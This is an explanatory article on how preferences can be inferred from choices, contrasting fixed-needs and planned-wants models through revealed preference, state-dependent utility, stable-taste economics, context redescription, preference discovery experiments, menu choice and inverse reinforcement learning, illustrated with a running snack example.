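# Inferring preferences from choices: fixed needs or planned, context-dependent wants

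## What is the difference between a fixed need and a planned want?

Inferring preferences from choices means working out what people want from what they do. Economists use sales records to estimate how shoppers would respond to a new price. Philosophers study what the inference assumes about the mind, and machine learning researchers write programs that learn human goals from how people act. Observers cannot see wants directly, so they need some account of how wants produce choices before they can treat a choice as evidence of a want.

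In the fixed-needs model, each choice reflects a stable ranking of the options themselves, so a person who takes chocolate ranks it above the other options. In the planned-wants model, a choice is a step in a plan, and the person values it for what she expects it to lead to in the circumstances.

"Need" and "want" are only labels for these modelling assumptions. In everyday speech, a need is something a person suffers without, whether or not she wants it, and many needs, such as thirst, come and go. An everyday want can be a passing, unplanned craving or an ambition held for forty years. "Preference" also has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists evaluation, favouring and choice ranking among the common ones, and uses the word for a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y".

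Suppose an office worker, Nora, orders fruit on Monday for her Friday afternoon snack. On Friday the trolley arrives with both fruit and chocolate, and she is free to swap. She takes the chocolate. At least four explanations are consistent with these two choices.

- Nora has a stable liking for chocolate. Monday's order was the odd one out; perhaps she ticked "fruit" because a colleague was looking.
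- Her need changed. She filled in the form after a large lunch and met the trolley after none.
- She lapsed. She ranked fruit higher on both days, for her health, but the chocolate was within reach, and by evening she regrets it.
- She followed a plan that the observer sees only in part. She meant all along to have fruit unless Friday's meeting ran through lunch. The form had no box for conditions.

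A caterer who wants to please Nora next week should do something different in each case: bring chocolate, ask whether she has eaten, bring only fruit, or look at her calendar. Yet the record of her behaviour is identical in all four. (How often an abandoned plan really is a mistake is a matter for experiments.)

### From choices to a ranking

Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, treats preference as a relation between two options. "I prefer to ride my motorcycle" is incomplete until the speaker adds what she prefers it to. A utility function *u* gives each option a number, so that the numbers reproduce the ranking:

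x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).

In this basic version the numbers carry the order and nothing else. Doubling all of them changes nothing.

The principle of revealed preference connects the ranking to behaviour. If someone chooses x when she could have had y, the observer infers that she prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. The economist Paul Samuelson started this line of work in 1938, when most economists thought utility could not be measured. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) quotes his aim of "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis" from economics. Beck separates three things that now share the name: Samuelson's research programme, the thesis that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and the much stronger claim that a preference simply is a pattern in someone's choices.

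Samuelson needed a test of whether choices hang together well enough to come from a ranking at all. His test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. A person who selects one batch of goods over another, he wrote, "does not at the same time select two over one". In terms of prices, suppose a shopper buys basket x⁰ at prices p⁰ and a different basket x¹ at prices p¹. Then

if p⁰·x¹ ≤ p⁰·x⁰, then p¹·x⁰ > p¹·x¹.

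If she could have afforded x¹ when she bought x⁰, then x⁰ must have been beyond her budget when she bought x¹. Otherwise she has chosen each over the other.

An exercise in the online textbook chapter *Revealed Preference* can be illustrated with fruit and chocolate. Fruit costs $1 and chocolate $2, and a shopper buys one piece of fruit and two bars for $5, when two pieces of fruit and one bar would have cost her $4. The prices then switch, and she buys two pieces of fruit and one bar for $5. This violates the axiom, because her old basket would have cost only $4. If she had instead bought each basket at the other set of prices, she would have spent $4 each time while the alternative cost $5. Those choices would be consistent but uninformative, because she would never have turned down either basket in favour of the other.

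According to the chapter, a violation can occur because the shopper did not pick the best basket she could afford, or because something changed that the observer missed. In Nora's case, the first cause is the lapse and the second is the changed need. A violation of the axiom shows that something is wrong with the fixed-needs model, but not which of the two causes produced it.

Whether Nora has violated anything depends on what the observer counts as one choice. Border imagines a diner who has a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. These may be three choices from one menu, in which case he seems indifferent among the dishes, or a single choice of a three-day sequence. Some economic models have a person choose one plan for her entire life, with a provision for every contingency. There is then only one observation, and Border writes that "almost nothing useful can be inferred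 from it". This is a serious warning for anyone who favours the planned-wants model, because if every choice belongs to one plan, no choice can count as evidence against that plan.

### What the chooser believes

Even Friday's choice, taken alone, shows that Nora likes chocolate only if she knew what she was picking up. She may have thought the fruit had run out. The philosopher Daniel Hausman made this kind of problem central to his case against revealed preference, and in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) he concluded that economists should abandon the notion. On his view, choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows the chooser's beliefs. Beck illustrates the argument with Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi paste thinking it is avocado cream. With the same preferences and a true belief, Sam would not have eaten it, so an observer who concluded that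 Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would predict Sam's next meal badly.

Defenders of revealed preference can reply that the observer should describe the options as the chooser understands them, so that Sam chose avocado cream. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, finds this inadequate. Suppose someone knows that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but mixes them up and takes the petrol. "Taking a cup of petrol" is among the options she believes she has, but nobody should conclude that she prefers petrol. Schwarz also thinks Hausman's objection applies more narrowly than it seems to, because simple consumer theory stipulates that shoppers know what they are getting, and theories of choice under uncertainty represent ignorance with probabilities. That is fair, but the observer still has to find out what the probabilities are.

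The difficulty grows when the value of an option varies with the person's condition. A state-dependent utility function has two arguments, the option and the state, and a person who orders in advance weighs the states by how likely she thinks they are:

U(x) = Σₛ p(s) · u(x, s).

Suppose chocolate is worth 3 units more than fruit to Nora when she is hungry and 1 unit less when she is not. On Monday, she should order fruit for Friday if she thinks the chance she will be hungry then is below one in four. If chocolate is worth only half a unit more when she is hungry, she should order fruit at any chance below two in three, even if she thinks hunger is quite likely. An order of fruit is therefore consistent with both a strong craving she doesn't expect and a weak craving she does expect.

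Economists have known the general form of this problem since the 1960s. As Tsakas (2025) states it, an observer can identify a person's beliefs from her choices only by adding the outside assumption that her utility does not depend on the state of the world.

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, accept that some such assumption is unavoidable and look for one that is hard to deny. They assume that money is worth the same to a person whichever way a coin lands. If she has just seen six heads in a row and accepts worse odds to bet on tails, then she must believe that tails is "due". If she also prefers winning blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads to the reverse, the observer can infer that she likes blueberries more, because she thinks tails is more likely. Without knowing about her mistaken belief, the observer could not tell which berry she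 prefers.

The same method works for beliefs about one's own future choices. In a hypothetical case, Köszegi and Rabin pay a person a small sum if she correctly predicts whether she will later choose an appetizer or a full entree. She bets on the entree when she is hungry today and on the appetizer when she is full, but her later choice depends only on how hungry she is then, so she is wrong whenever the two states differ. In Nora's case, a bet placed on Monday would help to distinguish an unforeseen need from a plan with a hidden condition, because a planner who expected the long meeting would bet on chocolate. The method still assumes that she would rather be paid than not, which no choice can confirm, but this is much safer than assuming that her tastes never vary.

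### Before and after: three meanings

Economists call a judgement made beforehand ex ante and one made afterwards ex post. The terms have at least three distinct uses.

The terms "ex ante" and "ex post" most commonly distinguish judgments by the information available. A lottery ticket that costs more than its average payout is a bad buy ex ante, but it is a good buy ex post if it wins. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* describes the difference as "the amount of uncertainty packed into the prospect evaluated". In this sense, Nora's order is ex ante, and her swap is ex post because she makes it when she knows how hungry she is.

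People also use the words for the time before and after an experience. Nora may know everything relevant about the bar in her hand and about her hunger, and still be wrong about how much she will enjoy it. Border cites work by the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec that distinguishes wanting from liking, since a person can want something and get no pleasure from it. So Friday's choice comes after the information and before the experience. An observer who treats it as conclusive about Nora's welfare has confused having the information with having had the experience.

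The philosopher Martin Peterson uses "ex ante" and "ex post" to describe the order of derivation rather than timing, as lukeprog explains in *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory*. In the standard approach, which Peterson calls ex post, an agent first states her preferences over risky acts. If these satisfy certain axioms, a theorist can describe her as if she assigned probabilities and utilities to outcomes and maximised expected utility. In Peterson's ex ante approach, she assigns the probabilities and utilities to outcomes first, and her preferences over acts follow from them. Peterson's example is a forty-year-old woman who wonders whether to divorce her husband. An ex post adviser tells her to work out her preferences over a large set of risky acts, including divorce, and check them for consistency. An ex ante adviser tells her to put numbers on her desires and beliefs and calculate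 what to do. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* draws the same contrast between "naive" theories, which begin with utilities, and standard ones, which construct utilities from preferences.

Anyone who infers utilities from behaviour is using Peterson's ex post direction, even when the behaviour is an advance order like Nora's. His ex ante direction suits a person deciding what to do, provided she can find her utilities. Peterson proposes deriving utilities from a person's uncertainty about her own choices, and one commenter on lukeprog's post tested this proposal. The commenter started with someone certain to take $30 over $20, but the resulting utilities implied that she would take the $20 a quarter of the time. Another commenter tried to save the proposal by separating her uncertainty before the calculation from her certainty after it. This repair restricts which uncertainties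 she can start with.

### Looking ahead

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, has its own vocabulary for plans. A reward function r(s, a) scores an action *a* taken in a state *s*, and stands for what the agent values. The action value adds what the agent expects to follow:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)].

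Here s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from that state on, E is an average over possible outcomes, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later reward.

Suppose Nora gets a reward of 3 from eating chocolate and 2 from eating fruit. She has a dinner on Friday evening, worth 5 to her after fruit but only 3 after chocolate, which dulls her appetite. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the action value of fruit is 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 and that of chocolate is 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, so she orders fruit. On Friday her host cancels the dinner. Fruit is now worth 2 and chocolate 3, so she chooses chocolate, even though her reward function has not changed.

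Inverse reinforcement learning runs the calculation backwards. The observer has the actions and looks for a reward function that would make sense of them, given a model of how the agent acts. If the agent always acts optimally, the reward function must satisfy

Qᵣ(s, a) ≥ Qᵣ(s, b) for every observed action *a* and every alternative *b*.

The subscript shows that the action values depend on the reward function being tested. A reward of zero for everything satisfies the inequality, so the inequality alone is not enough to identify the reward function. Setting γ to 0 reduces the formula to a comparison of immediate rewards, which is close to the fixed-needs model. An observer who did this would conclude from Monday's order that Nora prefers fruit to chocolate.

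### Three questions inside one contrast

In the example of the cancelled dinner, Nora has fixed values and also plans, so she fits neither side of the contrast between fixed needs and planned wants. The contrast combines three separate questions: whether a person's wants are stable, whether she looks ahead, and whether what she wants depends on the context.

How stable a person's wants are doesn't determine whether she plans ahead. Someone can have a lifelong taste for chocolate and eat it whenever it is offered, without thinking about dinner. Someone else's wants can shift with her hunger, and she can plan for this by ordering on Monday for the appetite she expects on Friday. A third person's tastes may change over time, yet she considers only what is in front of her. The fixed-needs model suits only the first of these people.

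The role of context is harder to determine, because an observer can often describe it as part of the options rather than part of the person's values. Beck discusses the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her choices conflict if the options are described only as "coffee" and "tea", but they are consistent if the options include "coffee on a relaxed day" and "tea before an important meeting".

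This move leaves an observer with less evidence. Schwarz asks what an observer may conclude when someone takes an apple and leaves a banana. She may like apples, want to leave the banana for the observer, or prefer whatever is on the left. If options are described in enough detail to allow for every such motive, down to the offer being made on a Monday afternoon in Paris, no option ever appears twice. The menu itself may matter too. Köszegi and Rabin point out that a person who always picks cake over a painful death might still be happier if someone imposed the death on her without a choice. Nobody believes this, but ruling it out requires assumptions beyond what her choices show.

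Economists usually stop the regress by assuming that people care only about certain things, often bundles of goods. Schwarz objects that the resulting utility functions misrepresent real people, who care about many other things. A bolder strategy is to let wants for particular goods change freely and explain the changes by deeper preferences that stay fixed.

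## Can changing choices be explained by preferences that never change?

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker pushed this strategy about as far as it can go. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they interpret the old maxim that there is no disputing about tastes to mean that nobody argues about tastes for the same reason that nobody argues about the Rocky Mountains: they will be there next year, and they are the same for everyone. Most people take the maxim to mean that an argument must stop once it comes down to a difference in taste.

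Stigler and Becker objected to explaining changes in behaviour by changes in taste, because an economist can always give that explanation and it leaves nothing to investigate. They wanted economists to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, counting time and skill as well as money. They did not think anyone could prove directly that tastes are stable, so they asked readers to judge the assumption by how much it explains.

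### Goods as means to fixed ends

Preferences for particular goods change. Becker (1976), in *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior*, therefore takes the stable preferences to be for "fundamental aspects of life" such as health, prestige, sensual pleasure, benevolence and envy. An orange or a car is only an input that a household combines with time and skill to produce something it wants for its own sake.

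This explanation is already inconsistent with the simple fixed-needs model, because Nora could rank health and pleasure the same way all her life and still rank fruit and chocolate differently every week.

Part of the machinery came from the economist Kelvin Lancaster. Lancaster (1976), in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, a paper he first published ten years earlier, assumes that goods possess characteristics in fixed proportions and that consumers have preferences over the characteristics. In the simplest version,

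z = Bx,

where x lists the quantities of goods, z lists the quantities of characteristics, and B records how much of each characteristic a unit of each good contains. If Nora wants energy and freshness from a snack, an observer who has learned how she trades one against the other can predict what she will make of a cereal bar that she has never seen. Knowing only that she ranks fruit above chocolate would be no help.

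The model also limits how many different goods an efficient consumer needs. Lancaster (1975), in *The Theory of Household Behavior*, shows that a consumer who cares about two characteristics never needs more than two goods, however many the shop sells. If Nora regularly buys five different snacks, she may be shopping inefficiently, the observer's list of characteristics may be too short, or she may be shopping for two people. Lancaster gives an example with six goods and two characteristics in which each member of a couple efficiently buys two goods. Their joint receipts show four, so an observer who thinks they are one person will wrongly conclude that the purchases are inefficient.

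### A growing taste for music

The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Marshall treated this as a change in the man. Stigler and Becker kept the man's tastes constant and let his skill grow. In their model, a listener has the utility function

U = U(M, Z),

where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else she enjoys. She produces appreciation from listening time, t, and skill, S. Her past listening and her education build the skill.

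Suppose Nora divides ten free hours a week between listening to string quartets and walking. An hour of walking always gives her one unit of Z, while an hour of listening gives her S units of appreciation, M. Her utility function is always U = √M + √Z. If she considers each week separately, she does best by listening for 10S/(1 + S) hours.

| Skill (appreciation per hour) | Time needed for one unit | Hours she listens | Appreciation she gets |
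|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 hours | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 hour | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 minutes | 8 | 32 |

Her listening time quadruples only because the amount of time she needs to gain a unit of appreciation has changed, though her friends conclude that she has fallen in love with Haydn. Economists call this kind of cost, which isn't charged in a market, a shadow price.

Growing skill does not always lead to more listening. With the equally stable function U = −1/M − 1/Z, Nora is less willing to give up walking for music. As her skill rises from 0.25 to 4, she cuts her listening from 6.7 hours to 3.3, while her appreciation rises from 1.7 units to 13.3. Stigler and Becker argue more generally that listening time is more likely to grow with experience when demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that it responds strongly to price.

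Their listener also looks ahead. For her, the shadow price of appreciation is

π = w/MP − A,

where w is the value of an hour, MP is the extra appreciation she gets from one more hour of listening, and A is the value of the future time that today's practice will save. A falls towards zero as she runs out of years in which to use the skill. A young woman may therefore sit through quartets she barely enjoys, as an investment. She has fixed tastes and a plan, and an observer who counted her hours at the concert hall as a measure of present pleasure would overestimate it.

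For harmful addictions, Stigler and Becker reverse the sign of A, because consumption today makes later consumption less productive. Their example is a heroin user who seeks euphoria. If M in the utility function −1/M − 1/Z stands for euphoria, and the euphoria he gets from each unit of heroin falls from 1 to 0.25, he raises heroin's share of his budget from 50 per cent to 67 per cent, although he gets only a third as much euphoria as before. His use grows even though his utility function stays the same. Stigler and Becker add that a user who accurately foresaw all this would be worse off if someone had prevented him from using heroin. This conclusion assumes accurate foresight, which his heroin use alone cannot confirm.

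Stigler and Becker explain other apparent changes of taste in the same way. If an advertisement persuades a buyer, rightly or wrongly, that a necklace confers twice as much prestige, she pays half as much for the same amount of prestige. Older people keep their customs when the world changes because they have few years left to profit from new skills. Fashion produces social distinction, which is scarce, so when some people dress better, others must spend more to keep their place. Stigler and Becker therefore expect people in rich countries to follow fashion more closely than people in poor ones, even if their tastes are the same.

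This explanation is ingenious and partly testable, but nobody can observe music appreciation or the stock of skill behind it. A record of Nora's listening hours fits growing skill and constant taste as well as it fits constant skill and growing taste. A writer in Mises Daily, an outlet of the free-market Mises Institute, objects that Stigler and Becker "define changes in taste out of existence". Becker assumes that someone who passes up an apparent gain faces a cost that outsiders may be unable to see, and he admits that this completes his theory in an "almost tautological" way. On this approach Nora never lapses, because if she takes the chocolate against her own plan, the fruit must have had a hidden cost, such as the effort of resisting.

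Becker defends the approach by arguing that physicists do something similar when they posit unobserved uses of energy to preserve the law of conservation, and that what matters is whether the completed system yields predictions. He lists several about health. For instance, higher wages should raise both health and spending on medical care, while more education should improve health even as spending falls. He thought the evidence was consistent with them. Such predictions do support treating health as something people produce, but a theorist could accept them and still allow tastes to change. Economists nonetheless went on extending the approach. Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, treats past experiences and social influences as stocks of personal and social capital, respectively. Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, models even virtue as a form of human capital, and so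 as a means of satisfying preferences rather than a preference itself.

### Circumstances inside the preference

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has a simpler way to keep a preference fixed while choices vary, which is to include the circumstances in the preference. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, he imagines preferring apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or preferring oranges only after a whole week of apples. Both rules are state-dependent utility functions that never change. In the second, the state includes the eater's past choices.

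Someone who eats apples from Monday to Friday and an orange on Saturday might always want oranges on Saturdays, or she might be tired of apples. To find out which, an observer could give her pears from Monday to Friday instead. On Saturday she will want an orange if the day was the reason, and an apple if she had been tired of apples.

Jessica Taylor, who also works on AI safety, makes this kind of test a general requirement. She argues that a claim about someone's actual values should fit their present behaviour and also predict what they would do in substantially different situations, such as if they had other information or expected people to behave differently. To make such predictions, an observer needs a good model of the whole person, including what they believe and how they reason.

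Asking people about themselves may not supply such a model. Armstrong considers someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly believes she will still want apples. Her answer today would mislead an observer about tomorrow, which he takes as a strong practical reason to assess preferences over time. In theory, she could have a preference about her preferences that accounts for the change, such as wanting to follow her different tastes at different times. She might show it by choosing a mixed bowl of fruit over a bag of apples. These higher-order preferences can also depend on odd conditions. Armstrong's companion post, *conditional meta preferences*, includes a person who would want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but to drop it if most of her social group did.

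### When any behaviour fits

Each condition added to a fixed preference makes it easier to defend, and with enough conditions it can fit any set of choices. Dietrich and List (2016) prove this in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* by replacing each option x with a pair (x, K), where K is the context in which x is available. Suppose someone takes the apple when offered an apple, a banana and a coconut, but takes the banana when offered only the apple and the banana. No ranking of the three fruits can produce both choices. Under the new description, however, "banana with a coconut on the table" and "banana with no coconut" are different options. Every option now occurs in exactly one context, so no choice can contradict another.

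A utility function for the new options takes one line to write:

u(x, K) = 1 if the person chose x in context K, and 0 otherwise.

If K includes the date, this unchanging function fits the choices of a glutton, an ascetic and someone who decides everything by tossing a coin. But it cannot predict the next choice, because the next context is not yet on the list. The Paris School of Economics, in its summary of the paper, calls this kind of exercise "postdicting".

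Redescription is sometimes perfectly reasonable, though, and this is why an observer cannot simply ban it. The philosopher John Broome discusses Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences run in a circle. But Maurice may think that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is a mountain and harmless when the alternative is Rome. If these are two different outcomes, he has a consistent ranking:

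home, having turned down Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home, having turned down the mountain.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome worries that any circular preferences could be made consistent by distinguishing outcomes more finely, so the requirement of consistency would rule nothing out. He proposes distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Someone must then decide whether it is rational for Maurice to care about cowardice before anyone can call him inconsistent. Broome uses this to argue against moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the Humean view on the ground that standard decision theory already assumes that the description of a decision problem captures everything relevant.

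Broome's rule suits someone judging preferences better than someone observing them, whoever is right about rationality. People care about many things they have no good reason to care about. An observer who treated the thirteenth and fourteenth floors as the same would find a superstitious hotel guest inconsistent and would assign her the wrong room.

Dietrich and List limit how an observer can redescribe options by asking what the chooser notices. The observer first commits to a limited list of properties that might matter. In any context, some of these are salient to the chooser, who takes the option whose bundle of salient properties she ranks highest. Their Polite Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind but otherwise likes large fruit, so when offered two small apples and a big banana, she takes an apple. Weak-willed William does the same until someone adds a chocolate-covered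 pear to the basket. The smell makes him forget his manners, and he takes the banana.

This theory could turn out to be wrong about William. Dietrich and List allow different properties to be salient in two contexts only if the contexts differ in some listed property, such as the presence of chocolate. If William were polite on Tuesday and greedy on Wednesday, and the baskets did not differ in any listed property, the theory could not explain his choices. But an observer could make the theory fit any choices again by adding the property "being this option in this context" to the list for every case.

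Even a short list of properties can support several explanations of the same choices. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, where the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue. He asks why a theorist couldn't name cup colour as the salient property, since it predicts the same choice. Dietrich and List suggest favouring small, stable sets of properties and using evidence other than choices, such as what people report or how their brains respond. But favouring small sets does not settle Schwarz's case, because the colour red is as simple a property as the taste of coffee. An obvious way to tell the two explanations apart is to serve the coffee in a blue cup, which is a simple case of what Taylor requires.

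### Preferences made on the spot

Many psychologists would say that there is often no hidden ranking to find until someone asks for a choice. In experiments from 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many participants chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic came to think that people construct preferences as they answer, and that choosing and pricing lead them to construct different ones. Dietrich and List quote a similar view from the psychologist Eldar Shafir and his colleagues, who wrote that people "often seek and construct reasons in order to resolve the conflict".

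Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tried to show how arbitrary the starting point can be. They presented 55 business students with six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether she would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then stated the most she would pay. A random draw decided which of the two answers would determine a real purchase, so she had a reason to answer both honestly.

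Students whose numbers fell in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Yet nearly all of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. An irrelevant number had raised or lowered the amounts they would pay, but their relative valuations were still sensible.

A defender of fixed preferences could redescribe the keyboard as "a keyboard, after thinking about the number 88". This would make the choices consistent but wouldn't explain them, since a high social security number gave no student a reason to want a keyboard more. The experiment therefore counts against treating a stated price as a measure of a stable want. It is weaker evidence against the claim that people have a stable order of preference among similar goods. The size of the effect is also in doubt, because Fudenberg,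 Levine and Maniadis found very weak effects when they repeated the procedure with common market goods in 2012.

### Preferences found by trying

The economists Jason Delaney, Sarah Jacobson and Thorsten Moenig take a position between these two. In their model, people have fixed tastes that they have to discover. One of the three assumed she would dislike celeriac until she tried it and found that she likes it. An observer would have seen her preference change, although her taste had stayed the same.

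Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, cite experiments in which feedback makes choices more consistent. In one, repetition reduced the Allais paradox, a well-known inconsistency in choices between gambles, only when people received feedback. We would expect this if people are learning, but it is harder to explain if they construct a new preference each time, unless feedback also teaches them how to construct it.

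Trying something new, however, means giving up something familiar. In the model, a person samples an unfamiliar good only if what she might gain over the rest of her life outweighs what she gives up now. She is less likely to try it if she is impatient, poor or unlikely to live long, or if the good is rare or expensive. She will try a food she overrates and learn that she was wrong, but she may never try one she underrates.

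To test this, Delaney and colleagues ran an online game with 646 participants. Each had a budget for ten invented fruits, which were only sometimes available, and bread, which was always available and worth 65 points. Each fruit was worth between 50 and 80 points, but participants had only a rough guess at its value until they bought one unit and learned the true value. The game lasted 10 rounds for some and 20 for others, and points were converted into money.

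Only 16 per cent of participants with 10 rounds tried everything, compared with 50 per cent of those with 20. Participants contradicted their earlier choices less often over the later rounds, and the remaining errors were mostly pessimistic, as the model predicts. In 21 per cent of choices, people made a plain error by taking a good they had already tried when one they knew to be better was available, though the difference was usually small.

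The experimenters fixed the values in the game, so it cannot show that real tastes are fixed. But it shows that even when tastes are fixed, settled behaviour can be weak evidence of what they are. At the end, about a third of the participants had tried every fruit they guessed was better than bread, but had missed at least one that actually was. An observer who saw such a person pass over that fruit every time would wrongly conclude that she liked bread better.

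## What do choices made in advance reveal about later wants?

The participants in the fruit game bought things for immediate use. People also make choices that only determine which options they will have later. Suppose Nora's order form had let her ask for both snacks to be on Friday's trolley, or for the chocolate to stay in the kitchen. An observer could then have learned from her request whether she expected her appetite to vary and whether she trusted herself near chocolate.

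Economists call such a set of options a menu. The person picks a menu first and an item from it later, as a diner does when she books a restaurant and orders when she gets there.

### Keeping options open

Suppose a diner books a table for a night several months away. She is equally likely to be in a fish mood or a steak mood that evening, with these utilities:

| | Fish mood | Steak mood |
|---|---|---|
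| Fish | 10 | 2 |
| Steak | 4 | 8 |

Today, a restaurant that serves only fish is worth (10 + 2)/2 = 6 to her, and one that serves only steak is worth (4 + 8)/2 = 6. At a restaurant that serves both, she can have fish in one mood and steak in the other, so it is worth (10 + 8)/2 = 9. In general, a menu A is worth

V(A) = Σₛ p(s) · max u(x, s),

where p(s) is the probability of mood s and the maximum is over the items x on the menu. This differs from the formula for Nora's advance order only in that the diner picks her item after she learns her mood.

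The economist Tjalling Koopmans raised the idea in 1964, in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out what an observer may infer from it. Kreps starts with a person's ranking of menus, assumes nothing about moods, and requires the ranking to meet two main conditions. First, she must rank a menu at least as high as any shorter menu contained in it. Second, if adding soup to a menu is worth nothing to her, adding soup to a longer version of that menu must also be worth nothing. Anyone whose ranking meets these conditions chooses as if she were uncertain about her later tastes and valued each menu by its best item in each mood, even if she has no list of moods in her head.

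This gives an observer a test that single orders cannot provide. A diner who has a fixed ranking of dishes and knows she will want fish gains nothing from steak on the menu. If she pays more for a restaurant that serves both dishes than for one that serves only fish or only steak, her choice is evidence against the simple fixed-needs model. The model may still be right, because she may be unsure how good the fish will be rather than what she will want. If the catch is sometimes poor, someone who always prefers fresh fish has good reason to want steak as a backup. Some people also enjoy having a choice, whether or not they use it.

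### Paying for fewer options

People sometimes pay to have less to choose from, which breaks Kreps's first condition. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but knows that by noon she will crave a hamburger. They give each dish two numbers: u is its value to her when it is the only thing she can have, and v measures how tempting it is. A menu is then worth

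U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y).

She eats whatever has the highest sum of u and v. The cost of self-control is the temptation value, v, of the most tempting item minus that of the item she eats. Suppose a salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 6 and v = 3.

| Menu | What she eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Salad and burger | Salad | 10 − 3 = 7 |
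| Burger only | Burger | 9 − 3 = 6 |

Adding the burger to the salad menu lowers the menu's value to her by 3 units. An observer who saw only her lunches would conclude that the burger made no difference, because she eats the salad from both menus that include it. If the burger's temptation value rose to 5, its total of 11 would exceed the salad's 10 and she would eat it. The joint menu would then be worth 11 − 5 = 6, the same as the burger alone. So her ranking of the menus depends on whether she expects to resist or to give in.

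In this model, her preferences do not change between morning and noon. She always wants salad with no burger on the menu, and always minds resisting one. Treating "salad beside a burger" as different from "salad" resembles the redescription that let a theorist fit any behaviour, but some choices would contradict Gul and Pesendorfer's theory. They assume that if someone likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the two menus combined rank no higher than A and no lower than B, a condition they call set betweenness. The diner who wants both fish and steak violates it.

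A person may also worry about more than one craving. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, describe someone who wants to eat a healthy snack but may develop a taste for something sweet or something salty. Keeping a sweet snack in the cupboard with the healthy one is a risk on some days, and keeping a salty one there is a risk on others, so a cupboard with all three is worse than one with the healthy snack and either of the others. Gul and Pesendorfer knew that their condition excluded some plausible kinds of temptation, and accepted this to stay close to the standard theory. Dekel and colleagues allow both motives at once, so a person can value the extra options in some moods and wish she didn't have them in others.

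As a first approximation, wanting more options is a sign of uncertain needs and wanting fewer is a sign of temptation. It is much less safe to infer that people who don't limit their options aren't tempted, because people who wrongly expect to stick to their plans see no reason to restrict themselves (Dean, 2022, *Time Preferences*, lecture slides). Someone who keeps a cupboard full of biscuits, for example, may never be tempted by them or may not have noticed that she is.

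### How likely is a mood, and how much does it matter?

If the diner wants both dishes because her mood varies, we would like to know which moods she expects, how likely she thinks each one is and how strongly she will feel in each.

Kreps's own model does not even determine which moods the diner expects. Dekel and colleagues give an example with three dishes, which we can call fish, steak and pasta. The diner prefers longer menus to shorter ones. She may have one favourite on any evening, worth 2, and be indifferent between the other two, worth 1 each. Or she may always have a definite order, with values of 2, 1 and 0, and the order is fish–pasta–steak, steak–fish–pasta or pasta–steak–fish. If we add up the value of the best dish on the menu in each of the three moods, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 in the first case and 3, 5 and 6 in the second. Both accounts therefore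 imply the same ranking of menus.

Their solution is to put lotteries on the menu. An observer offers her a menu of fish or a coin toss between steak and pasta, then asks whether she wants to add a coin toss between fish and steak. If she has one favourite and is otherwise indifferent, the extra toss is never better than what she already has, and the menu's value stays at 5. If she has a definite order, she will want the extra toss on the evening when steak is her favourite and fish comes second, so the menu's value rises from 4.5 to 5. Dekel and colleagues prove that, with enough menus of this kind, an observer can identify the set of possible later preferences, provided that each satisfies expected utility theory.

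Even an unlimited supply of such menus does not separate the probability of a mood from its strength. Compare the diner's original moods with another pair:

| | Chance | Fish | Steak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original:** fish mood | 1/2 | 10 | 4 |
| **Original:** steak mood | 1/2 | 2 | 8 |
| **Alternative:** fish mood | 1/4 | 20 | 8 |
| **Alternative:** steak mood | 3/4 | 4/3 | 16/3 |

In the alternative, she expects to want fish rarely, but to want it badly when she does. Fish alone is still worth 5 + 1 = 6, steak alone is worth 2 + 4 = 6, and both are worth 5 + 4 = 9. Every other menu of these dishes also keeps its value, because the formula uses only the product of a mood's probability and its utilities, which stays the same when one is halved and the other doubled. Nora's advance order of fruit was ambiguous in the same way.

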